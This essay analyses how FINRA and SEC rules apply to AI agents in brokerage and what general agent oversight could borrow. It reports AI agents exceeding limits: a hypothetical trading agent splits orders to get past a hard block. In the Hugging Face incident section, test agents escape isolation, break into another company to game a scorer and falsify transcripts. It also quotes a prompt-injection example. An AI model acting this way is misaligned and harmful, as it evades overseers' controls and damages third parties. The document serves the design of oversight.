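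Firms cannot review messages they have failed to capture. Employees and customers keep moving to new apps, and firms depend on vendors to build the connections that archive messages from those apps. If 500 of the 5,000 newsletters went out through an app that the firm did not archive, no sample from the archive could include them, and an AI reviewer working from the archive could not check them either. A firm should therefore compare the number of messages sent with the number archived before it relies on any sample.

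Several supporters of the proposal also wanted examples of what FINRA would accept, including whether a firm may rely on documented sampling. FINRA could ask each firm to state the fault rate it wants to detect, the probability of detecting it, and what it will do when it finds a fault, instead of setting one sample size for everyone. A firm that checks 300 newsletters would then have to explain why a 5% chance of missing 50 faulty ones is acceptable.

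## AI agents inside brokerage firms

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as planning them. It might read a customer's request, look up the account and transfer the money before anyone at the firm has seen the request. When a language model only drafts a newsletter, the firm can still decide not to send it if it is misleading. FINRA has described the risks of agents and suggested some precautions, but it has no requirement specific to agents.

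### What FINRA has said about agents

In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA described agents as systems that can plan, make decisions and act towards a goal "without predefined rules or logic programming". It listed six risks specific to agents and added that the problems of generative AI, such as hallucinations and bias, still apply.

| Risk | FINRA's concern | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
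| Autonomy | The agent acts without a person's approval | It refunds a fee to 900 customers before anyone checks whether the firm owed it |
| Scope and authority | It goes beyond what the user intended or allowed | A customer wants to sell some shares in one company, and it sells them all |
| Auditability | Long chains of steps make results hard to trace | It rejects an account transfer after 40 steps, and staff cannot find the mistake |
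| Sensitive data | It may store, disclose or misuse private information | It includes a customer's tax number in a query to an outside service |
| Domain knowledge | A general-purpose agent may not know the industry well enough | It marks a short sale as an ordinary sale |
| Reward design | A badly chosen goal may lead it to harm investors, firms or markets | Its developers reward it for closing alerts quickly, so it closes them without investigating |

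Autonomy is an odd item on FINRA's list of AI agent risks, because FINRA defines agents partly by their ability to act autonomously. The item on scope and authority is more useful to a firm designing controls. For example, a firm could let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval and block larger ones. This would limit the agent's authority but leave it fully autonomous for small refunds.

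FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. These match the first four risks fairly well, but none deals directly with domain knowledge or reward design. Firms would have to look for those problems through testing, which FINRA suggests for generative AI in general.

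In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 blog post, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, repeated the risks and described six types of agent that firms were starting to explore. He also pointed out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. For example, a new trader who receives an ambiguous email will probably call the customer before selling everything in their retirement account, even if the firm's procedures don't cover this. With an agent, the firm has to write down the instruction to call or, better, block the sale.

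Neither text creates a requirement, and Ruppert ended his post with a disclaimer saying so. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) still described strong supervision, limits on authority and good logs as emerging "baseline expectations". Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) is closer to FINRA's wording, which is that firms remain responsible for supervising what agents do but face no new technology-specific requirements. But a firm that gave an agent access to customers' money with no limits would find it very hard to defend its supervision as reasonable under Rule 3110.

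### The rules in late 2026

FINRA plans to issue guidance after its September roundtable on AI. In its October agenda, still the latest edition at the end of November, it described the guidance as relating to the "use of AI tools in the application of FINRA Rules". This could mean how the rules apply to every AI tool, or only to the use of tools that help firms comply. The agenda item doesn't mention agents. The next obvious place for FINRA to say more is its 2027 oversight report, which it appeared not to have published as of early December.

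FINRA is also revising its guidance on *best execution*, a broker's duty to use reasonable diligence to get customers the best price available in the circumstances. This could affect trading agents sooner than new guidance on AI. FINRA held a forum on best execution in October and plans to start publishing the revised guidance in the first quarter of 2027. The duty applies to customers' orders that an agent executes, whatever FINRA decides about AI.

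Steve Randich, FINRA's technology chief, has said that AI does not change firms' obligations. He also expects that having accountable people in firms will become "even more important" as firms adopt agents, according to IT Brew. That is sensible, but the existing rules assign responsibility by role, and it can be hard to tell who holds which role when a firm uses an agent.

The SEC's (2026) examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, published on October 23, refer to AI as "super intelligence". WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) traces the term to a September 29 executive order that directs federal agencies to use it. A law-firm article in the National Law Review explains that the legal standards have not changed with the new term. FINRA, which is not a federal agency, still used "Artificial Intelligence" in its agenda two weeks after the order.

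SEC examiners will review firms' policies and procedures for monitoring AI in trading, fraud detection, back-office operations, anti-money-laundering work and compliance with Regulation Best Interest, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026). They can find a deficiency without a new AI rule, and a deficiency letter can lead to an enforcement referral, according to another article in the National Law Review. A firm that already has an agent trading should therefore write its monitoring procedures without waiting for FINRA's guidance.

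### Six types of agent and four levels of human involvement

FINRA has no scale for how closely people oversee an agent. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are national securities regulators, provides one in a toolkit it published in May 2026. The toolkit covers AI systems from traditional machine learning to agents (IOSCO, 2026). It is for supervisors and does not bind them or the firms they oversee (Regulation Tomorrow, *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets*, 2026).

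Mondaq reproduces the four levels:

- **Human-in-control:** the system cannot act on its own output, and a person decides whether to use it.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system acts only if a person approves.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system acts unless a person disapproves.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts without human involvement.

FINRA has not placed its six types of agent on this scale, and it describes human oversight as "varying" for three of them: software development, surveillance and trade execution. The placements below are therefore only a reasonable guess.

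| FINRA's type | Likely level | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational agents, which answer questions and carry out tasks | Out of the loop for answers; in the loop for payments | The firm lets the agent make small payments without approval |
| Software development agents, which write, test and fix code | In the loop | The agent can install its code without a person's approval |
| Fraud detection and prevention agents | In control if they only raise alerts | The agent can freeze an account, with staff able to reverse the freeze only afterwards |
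| Trade and anti-money-laundering surveillance agents | In control for alerts they pass to staff | The agent can close alerts that no person has read |
| Process automation agents, which FINRA says need "minimal human intervention" | On the loop or out of the loop | The firm adds an approval step for unusual cases |
| Trade execution agents, which can generate strategies and execute trades | Anywhere from in the loop to out of the loop | The firm changes how many orders a person must approve |

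The level depends on the action, so a single agent can operate at several levels. Closing an alert is an action, even if a surveillance agent otherwise only recommends alerts for investigation. If the agent closes 95 of every 100 alerts without human review, nobody will notice a bad closure unless the firm samples the closed alerts.

Oversight at the middle levels also depends on the person's time and knowledge. If a trader has half a second to stop an order, human-on-the-loop is hardly different from human-out-of-the-loop. IOSCO warns that human overseers may rely too much on AI (*automation bias*) and suggests that supervisors consider whether they know enough about the system to oversee it effectively. A firm could test this by adding a few deliberately bad proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewer approves.

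ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a post by a software vendor, claims that no large financial institution runs agents out of the loop on live trading risk. It gives no data for this. Conventional algorithms have sent orders for decades without anyone approving each one, so the absence of a person would not by itself make a trading agent new. It is the agent's unpredictability that makes the old rules harder to apply.

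### A worked example: a trade execution agent

A hypothetical mid-size firm executes large share orders for pension funds and other institutions. It builds an agent around a general-purpose language model rented from a technology company. A trader might type, "Buy 60,000 shares by 3:30 p.m. and stay below 10% of the market's volume." Every few minutes, the model receives prices, volumes and news headlines, then chooses the size, price and venue of the next order. A small conventional program sends the order.

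One of the firm's developers wrote the agent's standing instructions, or *prompt*, and connected the model to the market. The head of execution, a Securities Trader Principal, decides when the firm may use the agent. On an average day, the agent works on 400 customer orders and splits each into about 30 smaller ones, for a total of 12,000.

| Question | Position under the current rules | Status |
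|---|---|---|
| Is the agent an algorithmic trading strategy? | Yes. It generates orders for shares and sends them automatically | Clear |
| Would it still be one if a trader approved every order? | Possibly not, if the approval is "material intervention" | Arguable |
| Must anyone register because of it? | Yes, at least the person who monitors its performance | Clear |
| Must the developer register as its designer? | Probably, because the model could not trade until the developer adapted it | Arguable |
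| Who is responsible for strategies the model has learned? | FINRA has not addressed this | Unanswered |
| Must the firm test the agent? | Yes, it needs policies for testing and review | Clear |
| How many test runs are enough? | No rule or guidance gives a number | Unanswered |
| Do pre-trade controls apply? | Yes, in the same way as for any other order | Clear |
| Must a principal supervise the agent's trading? | Yes, because it is part of the firm's business | Clear |
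| Can a second AI system do most of the review? | It can select trades, but a principal remains responsible | Arguable |
| Must the firm keep order and trade records? | Yes | Clear |
| Must it keep the model's intermediate text? | It depends on whether the text is a business record | Unanswered |

### Approving orders or approving plans

The firm could have a trader approve every order. At ten seconds each, 12,000 approvals would take about 33 hours, which is more than five people could do in a 6.5-hour trading day. The traders would also have little time to think about each order, so their review would catch very little. If their approval still counted as material intervention, the agent would fall outside the registration rule.

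Alternatively, a trader could approve a plan for each customer order. The agent would propose a schedule, such as 20% of the shares before noon and the rest in the afternoon, and the trader would spend a minute checking it. Checking 400 plans would keep one person busy for the whole trading day. The trader would review the plan but not the 30 or so smaller orders that follow, so the agent would still clearly be an algorithmic trading strategy.

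Approving an agent's trading plans seems a better use of people's time than approving each order. A trader can tell that a schedule is too aggressive for a thinly traded stock, but can learn very little from a single order for 200 shares. If people approve only the plans, the firm needs automatic limits to keep the agent within them.

### Responsibility for what a vendor's model learned

Suppose the agent tends to delay a large part of each purchase until the last 20 minutes before the deadline, though its prompt contains no such instruction. The vendor's engineers trained the model on a huge amount of general text and may not know that anyone uses it to trade. The firm's developer knows about the behavior only from watching the results.

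Under the registration rule, somebody at the firm has to be "primarily responsible" for designing or developing the strategy. The rented model had no trading goal and no connection to a market until the developer supplied both, which looks much more like building an algorithm from a bought component than buying an algorithm. The firm might still argue that it bought a finished product, in which case only the person who monitors the agent would have to register, but that argument is weak.

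So the developer should probably register. If the head of execution chose the agent's objectives and the developer only implemented them, the head of execution may also be primarily responsible for the design, but is already registered in this example.

It is harder to say that either of them designed the agent's habit of buying late. The most workable reading makes whoever designs the agent responsible for its whole strategy, including the parts that come from the model. The designer chose the model, could have tested it and could have overridden the habit with a fixed schedule. But FINRA introduced registration so that someone would understand both the strategy and the code, and here nobody does, even if everyone who should register has passed the examination.

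A similar problem arises if the firm uses a software development agent to write an ordinary trading algorithm, because the agent cannot register. The closest precedent is FINRA's rule for algorithms commissioned from a vendor, which requires the employee who directs the vendor's work to register. By analogy, the employee who gives the software agent its task and directs its revisions should register. Someone who only approves the finished code might not be directing the work.

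### Changed prompts and silent updates

FINRA's footnote on a "significant modification" refers to changes to an algorithm's code that affect the logic and functioning of its strategy. Most of this agent's strategy is in the prompt and the model, and changing either may not require changing the code.

| Change | Is it a significant modification? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The developer raises the volume limit in the prompt from 10% to 20% | Probably, since it affects the strategy as much as a new benchmark would | Arguable |
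| A trader rewrites the prompt to make it clearer | Only if the agent then trades differently, which the firm has to test | Arguable |
| The firm switches to the vendor's newer model | Probably, if the agent then trades differently | Arguable |
| The vendor updates the model without telling the firm | The strategy may change, but nobody at the firm modified it | Unanswered |
| The agent saves notes on past trades and changes its timing because of them | The strategy changes, but no person modified it | Unanswered |

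A prompt written in English can replace several hundred lines of code, so it would be strange if a firm could avoid the registration rule by moving a strategy from code into a prompt and arguing that the prompt is only a setting.

The question matters most when an unregistered person edits the prompt. Anyone who can write English can do this, including a salesperson who wants faster trades for an important customer. The firm can avoid most of the uncertainty by letting only registered people edit prompts and by keeping every old version.

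A silent update to a vendor's model is mainly a problem for supervision, because registration doesn't help if no associated person made the change. The firm could rent a fixed version of the model, if the vendor offers one, and trade only with that version. This only postpones the problem, because the vendor will eventually retire that version.

### Testing an agent whose output varies

A firm can run a conventional algorithm repeatedly on the same past market data and usually get the same orders each time. A language model's answers vary between runs, and in a realistic simulation the differences grow because the agent's orders affect later prices. For example, if the agent buys 300 shares instead of 200 at 10:05, it faces different prices at 10:10.

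The firm can still repeat the test if it judges the results of many runs together. Suppose the agent mishandles 2% of orders when the market suddenly drops. If the firm simulates a drop 20 times, the chance of seeing no fault is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 150 runs, that chance falls to about 5%. The fault is worth finding because it could affect about eight of the firm's 400 customer orders on a day when the whole market drops.

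Comparing two versions of the model takes many more runs. If the old version fails 3 times in 150 runs and the new one fails 6 times in 150, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 2% to 4% by the usual statistical standard, the firm would need more than 1,100 runs of each version. That may be practical for a simulation that takes seconds, but probably not for one that replays a full trading day with a new model response every few minutes.

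FINRA's 2015 guidance on trading algorithms does not require tests to give identical results, so a firm could decide in advance that a version fails if it mishandles more than 1 in 150 simulated drops. Neither FINRA nor the SEC has said whether that is strict enough for an agent trading pension funds' money.

### An agent that works around a block

The Market Access Rule's checks apply to an AI agent's orders as they do to any others, but an agent may respond to a blocked order differently from conventional software.

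Suppose a customer wants 6,000 shares and the agent misreads this as 60,000. It sends an order for 5,000, which the firm's hard block rejects because the limit is 3,000 shares per order. The agent reads the error message and sends orders for 2,500 shares instead, and each one passes. The agent has not broken into anything or disabled a control, and splitting large orders is part of its job.

A second check, which compares the running total with the customer's original order of 6,000, would stop the third order for 2,500 because it would bring the total to 7,500. Knight Capital needed much the same check in 2012. The check has to take its figure directly from the customer's order, because using the agent's figure of 60,000 would repeat the agent's mistake.

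The agent also must not be able to change the limits. At GTS, staff decided that a working price block was faulty and switched it off. An agent with the same permissions could do that in seconds, whenever the block prevented it from finishing an order. It should not have email or chat access that would let it place an order with another broker, because that order would bypass the firm's own checks. FINRA's suggestion to monitor agents' system access is therefore as important here as the limits on orders.

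Agents that read news headlines are also exposed to *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions, such as "sell all holdings immediately", in text that a model will read. The president of CrowdStrike, a security company, predicted that "prompts are going to be the new malware", according to InvestmentNews. Pre-trade controls would limit the size of the resulting orders but might not stop them. The firm could reduce the risk by having a conventional program determine which security to trade and whether to buy or sell, and letting the agent choose only the timing and price.

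### Supervising the agent and recording its work

The principal's review of transactions under Rule 3110 can be risk-based, so the head of execution could review every order that cost the customer much more than expected, every blocked order and a random sample of the rest. Blocked orders matter even when no harm followed, because ten in one morning are a red flag that the agent may have misunderstood something.

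The firm has 12,000 orders a day, so it may want a surveillance agent to select trades for this review. The settings that a principal has to review would then include a prompt and a model. Nobody can fully inspect the model, so the principal would have to review test results as well. If both agents use the same vendor's model, they may also miss the same problems. A simple conventional alert, such as one for any purchase more than 1% above the day's average price, is a useful check on both.

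The firm must keep records of its orders and trades, but these show only what the agent did. To explain why the agent bought 2,500 shares at 10:05, the firm also needs the prompt, the model version, and the prices and headlines the model received. Running the model again may produce a different order, so the original log may be the only good evidence of what happened.

It is unclear how much of this log the law requires firms to keep. The trader's typed instruction sets the terms of an order, so the firm should certainly keep it. The text the model generates between steps is a harder case, because the Exchange Act requirement covers communications relating to the firm's "business as such", and text that only the program uses is not obviously a communication. Messages between two agents look more like communications, but FINRA has not said whether they count.

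Firms also have a reason to keep fewer records. The National Law Review article warns that documents a firm produces in an SEC examination may later become evidence in an enforcement action or private lawsuit. An agent's log could contain thousands of passages that look bad out of context. The SEC's examiners also plan to use AI, and Proskauer expects that they "may simply find more" with it, so a firm cannot count on the log being too long to read. Still, a firm that deletes the log will struggle to show that it supervised the agent at all, so keeping it seems safer for any agent that can trade.

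### When the customer's agent sends the orders

The firm has much less control if the agent belongs to a customer. Suppose a retail customer connects a personal agent to a brokerage account and tells it to "protect my savings if the market looks bad". One morning the agent sells everything and buys options that pay off if prices fall further.

When a customer's order reaches a broker, the broker must apply its pre-trade controls and look for manipulation, whether a person or an AI agent chose the order. TradingBlock's failure to detect spoofing would have been the same if the customer had used an agent. Nobody has to register as the agent's designer, because neither the customer nor the company that made the agent is an associated person of the broker. If the customer is another member firm, however, that firm's designers and monitors have to register.

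FINRA cannot discipline an ordinary customer. The SEC can bring a manipulation case against one, but such cases often depend on intent, and a customer who only asked an AI agent to protect their savings may not have intended anything unlawful. The company that supplied the agent might need to register as an investment adviser or a broker, depending on what it does and how it charges.

FINRA has not said in its rules and guidance on AI whether the customer has to accept the trades. The broker received orders with the right password and could not see the instruction behind them. Its account agreement probably makes the customer responsible for any order sent with that password, but a customer could argue that the agent exceeded its authority, which is a risk FINRA lists for AI agents.

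Rule 2360 requires the broker to assess the customer before approving options trading, but an agent may be choosing the trades. A customer's five years of options trading is very little evidence of how well their software handles options. A cautious broker could require customers to use a separate login for agents, with lower limits and no access to options until the customer applies for it. The broker could then disable a faulty agent without locking the customer out of the account.

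## What oversight of AI agents outside finance could borrow

Companies outside finance use AI agents to write software, answer customers and order supplies. They face much the same problem as a brokerage firm with a trading agent, because the software acts faster than staff can check it, and only people and companies can be held responsible for the results. FINRA has not offered its rules as a model for other industries. The table below adapts the duties in those rules to AI agents. The adaptations, and the judgments about whether they would work, are inferences from how the duties operate in brokerage.

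| Duty | Version for an AI agent | What makes it work in brokerage | Does that hold elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named supervisor | One person answers for each agent and can stop it | FINRA can bar a supervisor from the industry | Any company can name someone, but usually no outside body can bar them |
| Qualified designer | Whoever sets the agent's goals and permissions passes an examination | Trading has a common body of rules to test | Only in fields with detailed rules of their own |
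| Independent testing before release | People who did not build the agent test it before it gets real access | Firms can replay past market data | For some work, such as coding |
| Limits outside the system | A separate program blocks forbidden actions | Orders have a price, a size and an account | For spending, access rights and the rate of actions |
| Shut-off control | Staff can halt the agent and withdraw its access | Orders leave through connections the broker controls | Only if the company builds similar gateways |
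| Version records | A log shows the model, prompt, tools and permissions in use each day | FINRA can demand the records | Easy to keep, but few outsiders can demand them |
| Yearly testing and an executive's certificate | The same, with extra tests after major changes | FINRA can discipline whoever signs without a proper basis | Weak unless someone checks the certificate |
| Responsibility for vendors' tools | The company that uses the agent answers for it | Brokers are regulated specialists | Less fair to a small business that cannot test a model |

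Notice 15-09 only suggests independent testers, shut-off switches and archives of old code. The other duties rest on binding FINRA or SEC rules.

### People, tests and records

Naming a supervisor takes little effort. A hospital that lets an agent schedule operations could put one manager in charge of it, with a deputy for absences and a written list of what to check. The manager would also need the power to stop the agent and enough time to watch it. FINRA's rule sets no limit on how many algorithms a single principal can supervise, a gap other industries should avoid copying. The hospital could set a maximum number of agents per supervisor and lower it if unfinished reviews pile up.

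Examining designers would be harder to apply outside finance. The trading examination works because everyone who designs a stock-trading algorithm has to follow the same rules on short sales and manipulation. A general agent might draft a lease and then book a flight, and no single examination covers both. An examination makes more sense for designers of an agent with one job in a field that already has detailed rules, such as handling medical records. Even then, an examination like the Series 57 would not cover software skills.

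Independent testing suits some kinds of work better than others. A broker can replay a past trading day and count what went wrong, and a software company can run an agent's code against tests the agent has not seen. An agent that negotiates with suppliers is much harder to score, because people may disagree about whether a deal was good. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing the most advanced models, and that a certificate from a single date fails for systems that keep changing. A company should therefore repeat its tests whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or permission.

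Version records are the easiest duty to copy, because companies can keep them without agreeing on what good behavior is. The log has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. In brokerage, though, the records matter largely because FINRA can demand them, and a company that nobody examines could keep an excellent log without ever reading it.

A broker's shut-off switch works because every order leaves through connections the broker controls. A general agent may have a dozen passwords, a company credit card and tasks running on other companies' computers, so ending the program may leave some of its work running. The company needs a list of every account the agent can use and a way to withdraw access to all of them at once. It also has to plan for someone to finish the agent's incomplete work, such as booking a new date for a patient whose operation the hospital's agent has canceled.

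The yearly test would need to happen more often, since a company may change its agent's model several times a year. The executive's certificate loses most of its force where no regulator can discipline the person who signs it. An executive who signs a voluntary certificate mainly risks embarrassment, unless customers or investors relied on it.

The duty to answer for vendors' tools assumes that the buyer can test what it buys. A small broker finds this hard, and a florist with an off-the-shelf agent can't do it at all. The florist can still decide how much the agent may spend and which accounts it may open. A sensible rule would hold the florist responsible for those permissions and the vendor responsible for how the model behaves within them. FINRA's rules offer no precedent for holding the vendor responsible, because vendors are usually outside FINRA's jurisdiction.

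### Limits on actions that have no price

Trading agents differ from other agents mainly in how easily a company can limit them. Every order has a price, a size and an account, and price times size is a fair guide to how much harm the order could do. A broker can therefore block dangerous orders without knowing why anyone sent them. Most of a general agent's actions have no such measure. For example, an email that reveals a trade secret can do far more harm than one that confirms a lunch, but each counts as one email.

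Numeric limits still exist for spending and for the rate of actions, such as emails per hour. Access rights are yes-or-no, but like numeric limits, they can be enforced by a separate program that doesn't understand what the agent is trying to do.

Suppose a company that manages rental apartments uses an agent to arrange repairs. The agent may spend up to $400 per job and $2,000 a day, send up to 30 emails an hour, and read maintenance records but not payroll files.

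| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Book a plumber for $380 | Passes |
| Book a plumber for $3,800 after misplacing a decimal point | Blocked: over $400 |
| Email an incorrect rent reminder to 500 tenants | 30 go out in the first hour; the cap holds back the rest |
| Open the payroll file | Blocked: no access |
| Tell a tenant who smells gas to wait until Monday | Passes: one email, no cost |

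The last action is by far the most dangerous, and it has the smallest numbers. The company could send every message that mentions gas to a person, but that relies on a word list, and Webull's showed how much such lists can miss. It could have a second model check the messages, but it would then have to test that model as a broker tests its surveillance software. The safest option is probably to narrow the agent's job so that emergency reports go straight to a person.

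Numeric limits are still worth having because they take little effort and limit the damage from some serious failures. They should apply to the combined activity of all of a company's agents, as the Market Access Rule's financial thresholds apply to orders in aggregate.

A company can also set limits where harm has no natural measure. For example, it could let an agent delete at most ten files an hour, or delay every irreversible action by 15 minutes. These limits would give staff some time to notice harm.

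### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

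METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

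OpenAI missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. These are the main signs, from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July 5 response were unaware of the board |
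| June 27 | An alert led staff to the message board and the evaluation behind it | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| July 5 | Another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

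Neither OpenAI nor METR compared these events with FINRA's duties, so the judgments that follow are inferences from their accounts.

A named supervisor would plausibly have helped. The team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders of the July response each knew part of what had happened. One person responsible for the evaluations who received all three reports would have had a better chance of seeing the pattern. But the on-call staff in June knew about both the message board and the evaluation and still let the run continue, so the supervisor would also have needed a written rule, for instance that any forbidden internet access stops a run until someone records why it is safe to resume.

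A shut-off control would have helped only if someone had used it and kept the agents off. OpenAI took the affected service offline on July 5, but it resumed the evaluations two days later without fully understanding what had happened. Staff at the firm GTS made a comparable mistake when they disabled a working price block. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

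Stopping everything also took time. OpenAI began halting the runs on July 19 and reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by July 23, but it found another version, which it shut down on July 29. A complete record of which versions were running, and where, would probably have sped up the shutdown.

The incident exposes a weakness in limits outside the system. OpenAI's network controls were such a limit, meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents got past them by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software. Unlike a stock order, which cannot attack the program that checks its price, a capable agent may be able to attack whatever restrains it. OpenAI now plans several independent layers of control, so that one flaw is not enough to let an agent out.

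Rate limits might have given an earlier warning, since the agents' heavy activity had already knocked the internal service offline on July 4. The limits would have had to cover the agents' combined activity, because the 70,000 messages and files come to only about 58 per agent over roughly five days, which a limit on each agent could easily have allowed.

OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight. Still, an independent tester could have found the gap by comparing a list of evaluations with a list of what the monitors covered.

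That test would have needed to run more than once a year. The first break-in at Hugging Face came 60 days after the first message-board post on May 12, so a yearly test on a random date would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling in that period. A test before May 12 might still have found the missing monitoring.

The attack happened during testing, and the main model was never meant for release, so testing before release would not have helped. A duty to test would have to apply before an agent first gets access to tools, even inside a laboratory. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but not for the flaws the agents found.

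A qualified designer might have helped if the qualification covered how to design evaluations, which an examination like the Series 57 would not have taught. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A designer who understood the danger could have removed tasks that seemed impossible or rewarded agents for reporting them.

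Records helped METR's investigators afterwards. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, though agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, describes the observed falsifications as tests that were easy to notice, and OpenAI reports that none affected the logs its own monitors use. The episode supports keeping logs where agents can't alter them. It also shows that logs need a reliable method of review, because METR had so much text to read that it relied heavily on AI agents it described as often unreliable.

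Making OpenAI responsible for its vendors' tools would have changed little. The agents exploited flaws in another company's software, which OpenAI ran on its own systems. Nobody knew about those flaws, and being responsible for the software would not have revealed them.

### Can a named person control an agent?

A named supervisor is useful only if that person can influence what the agent does. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied several accidents involving highly automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person in an automated system can end up absorbing the blame. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organization for ethnographers working in industry.

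A trader who has half a second to stop an agent's order has the formal power to intervene but almost no chance to use it well. The same is true of a manager who has to approve 500 of an agent's emails a day.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, takes the objection further, arguing that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt flawed algorithms because a person is supposedly watching, and can then avoid accountability for the harm. On this view, naming a supervisor could make matters worse, because the company may deploy an agent it would otherwise have considered too risky.

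Recent experiments support part of this argument. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the second about 73%, although everyone was free to ignore the advice. The trial shows that trained people miss AI errors, but it was small, and because no physician faced a penalty for a mistake, it does not test whether people would catch more errors if they were liable for them.

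The usual reply is that liability mainly changes the company's incentives. A company that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to buy better controls, even if its supervisor can't catch every error. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a failure that does $10 million of damage, and a control costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance. The control prevents an average of $250,000 of damage a year, so a company that bears all the damage should buy it. If outsiders bear 90% of the damage and cannot recover it, the control saves the company only $25,000 a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

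When an AI agent outside finance attacks another company or misleads strangers, the victims may not know which agent was responsible, let alone be able to sue. Even a company that bears its own losses may misjudge the risk, as Knight Capital did.

Brokerage supervisors have some protection against being scapegoated, because the firm keeps final responsibility and the Exchange Act gives a defense to supervisors who followed adequate procedures. An industry that adopted named supervisors without these protections would come much closer to what Elish describes.

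Companies outside finance could also borrow an idea from Green, who wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. A company could test this, as a broker could, by planting errors in an AI agent's work and counting how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches 3 out of 20, the company should not claim that a human is in control.

A company can be held responsible for its models even if it doesn't fully control them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that the Hugging Face attack shows both that AI laboratories are responsible for their models' behavior and that they don't fully control the most advanced ones. Rule 3110 is based on a similar idea about employees, whom a firm must supervise but cannot fully control.

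### The institutions behind the duties

A company outside finance could adopt all eight duties and later drop them. Brokers cannot, because they have to belong to FINRA, its examiners can demand information, it can impose sanctions, and the SEC can step in if FINRA fails to do its job. AI developers and most companies that use agents are not subject to any equivalent system.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, resembles FINRA's system on paper. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that breaks it can stay in business. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that the federal government's process for evaluating new models, which began in August, is also voluntary.

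State laws can provide some of what the accord lacks. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois and California have also passed laws on AI audits. If a law requires an audit, a company can't avoid it by declining to sign an accord. But an auditor that can only report its findings is a weaker check than a FINRA examiner, and even weaker if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

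METR's investigation at OpenAI shows that whoever controls access can limit what outside investigators examine and report. Three investigators spent a total of six days on the premises. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, which a FINRA examiner would probably have examined first.

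METR praised OpenAI's openness, took no payment, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. But unlike FINRA's examiners, METR needed an invitation, and it acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgments in drafting and editing.

Several people in the AI industry want something closer to permanent examination. METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Permanent access would solve the problem of short visits, but the company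 can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

Examiners also need technical skill. FINRA has used machine learning in its market surveillance for about a decade, according to remarks by its technology chief, Steve Randich, reported by IT Brew. A body overseeing AI agents would need comparable tools and would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies it examines.

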